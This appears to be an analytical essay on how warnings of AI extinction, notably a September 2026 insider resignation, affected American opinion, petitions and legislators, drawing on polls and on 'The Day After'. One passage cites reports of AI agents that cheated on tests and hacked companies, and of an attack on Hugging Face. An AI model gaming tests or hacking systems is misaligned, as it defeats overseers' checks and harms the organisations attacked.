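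Governments have cut back or delayed some work on AI's present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped covering bias in 2025 while it continued to study loss of control, and the EU has postponed its rules on AI that sorts job applications. Fear of extinction alone doesn't explain either decision, since both governments were also worried about growth or relations with Washington. Critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms seem to be wrong about the public, but they could still be right about budgets and legislators' time, where nobody has run a comparable test.

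### The surge of attention in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation was a much larger test of extinction warnings than any experiment, but it had no control group. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was repeating a familiar warning, and asks why this one spread when so many others had not.

Polls that repeat the same question best show whether opinion has changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks general feelings about AI in daily life. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos series about AI's effect on society. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers fear of extinction.

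| Opinion among Americans | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

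General concern hardly changed over three years of warnings. It had jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT and the first famous extinction statements both appeared in that period, so the warnings may not explain the rise. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll after Coxon's resignation could be chance, since two polls of this size can easily differ by four points.

In YouGov's figures, only liberals became more worried, although conservatives could read the same warnings, so the message alone can't explain the change. People may have followed politicians they trusted. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Trump called the fear a hoax in September, and the Pentagon also rejected the warning. However, YouGov's comparison goes back to 2023, so some of the divergence probably came before Coxon.

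In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. But most Americans already wanted limits on superintelligence in 2025, so the September warnings may have added little to this support.

There is less evidence that these warnings move people to act. One letter asking Congress to regulate AI, Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, cited Coxon and had 1,604 signatures by late September. According to the letter, his post had more than 70 million views, which is one signature for every 44,000 views. Many of those viewers lived outside the United States or never saw the letter, so this ratio greatly understates how many would have signed. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to Senate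 leaders, had 29,455 signatures by late October.

ControlAI says more than 30,000 people used its tools in 2025 to send over 160,000 messages about superintelligence to American and British lawmakers. The Care2 petition attracted almost as many people within weeks, but signing a petition takes less effort than writing to a legislator, and joining a group or attending a march takes more than either. PauseAI and its allies drew just over 300 people to a march in London in February 2026, so a few thousand at the next one would be a large increase.

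Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement and then fell, and that the Bletchley summit barely affected them. A smaller rise in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". Their data end a year before Coxon resigned, but the pattern suggests that a single warning seldom holds the public's attention for long.

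Legislators were paying attention before Coxon spoke. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws said that agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links congressional interest to the attacks. It adds that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge action, so some of the pressure on legislators that week came from a company rather than from voters.

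Neither the incidents nor Coxon's position as an insider can explain the public's reaction on its own. The incidents were already in the news before he resigned, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike caused much less alarm when they left OpenAI with similar concerns in 2024. Coxon had two advantages over them. Recent events made his warning easier to believe, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Americans may also have found an employee who gave up his job more credible than an executive, since Quinnipiac University found that 74% of them have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

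The most likely explanation is that the incidents and the insiders' warnings reinforced each other. An experiment could separate their effects by showing people the same warning from either an Anthropic researcher or an outside professor, with or without an account of the attack on Hugging Face. It could also measure whether people act by giving everyone a real form for writing to their representative.

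### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more salient, citing a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak.

The film is awkward for their theory because it was about mass death and a kind of war that its viewers had never experienced. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a reasonable point about Europe and Japan, but it is less persuasive for American viewers, most of whom had never lived through an air raid.

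The film's effect on opinion is also disputed. In 1986 William Adams and colleagues reported that surveys taken just before and after the broadcast showed almost no change in Americans' views on nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Coxon's audience was similar in this respect, because about half of Americans had told YouGov a year earlier that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

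The most important viewer of *The Day After* was President Reagan, who watched it at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, but both aims were already his policy. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. By then, however, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, and even before seeing the film Reagan had said he wanted fewer nuclear weapons.
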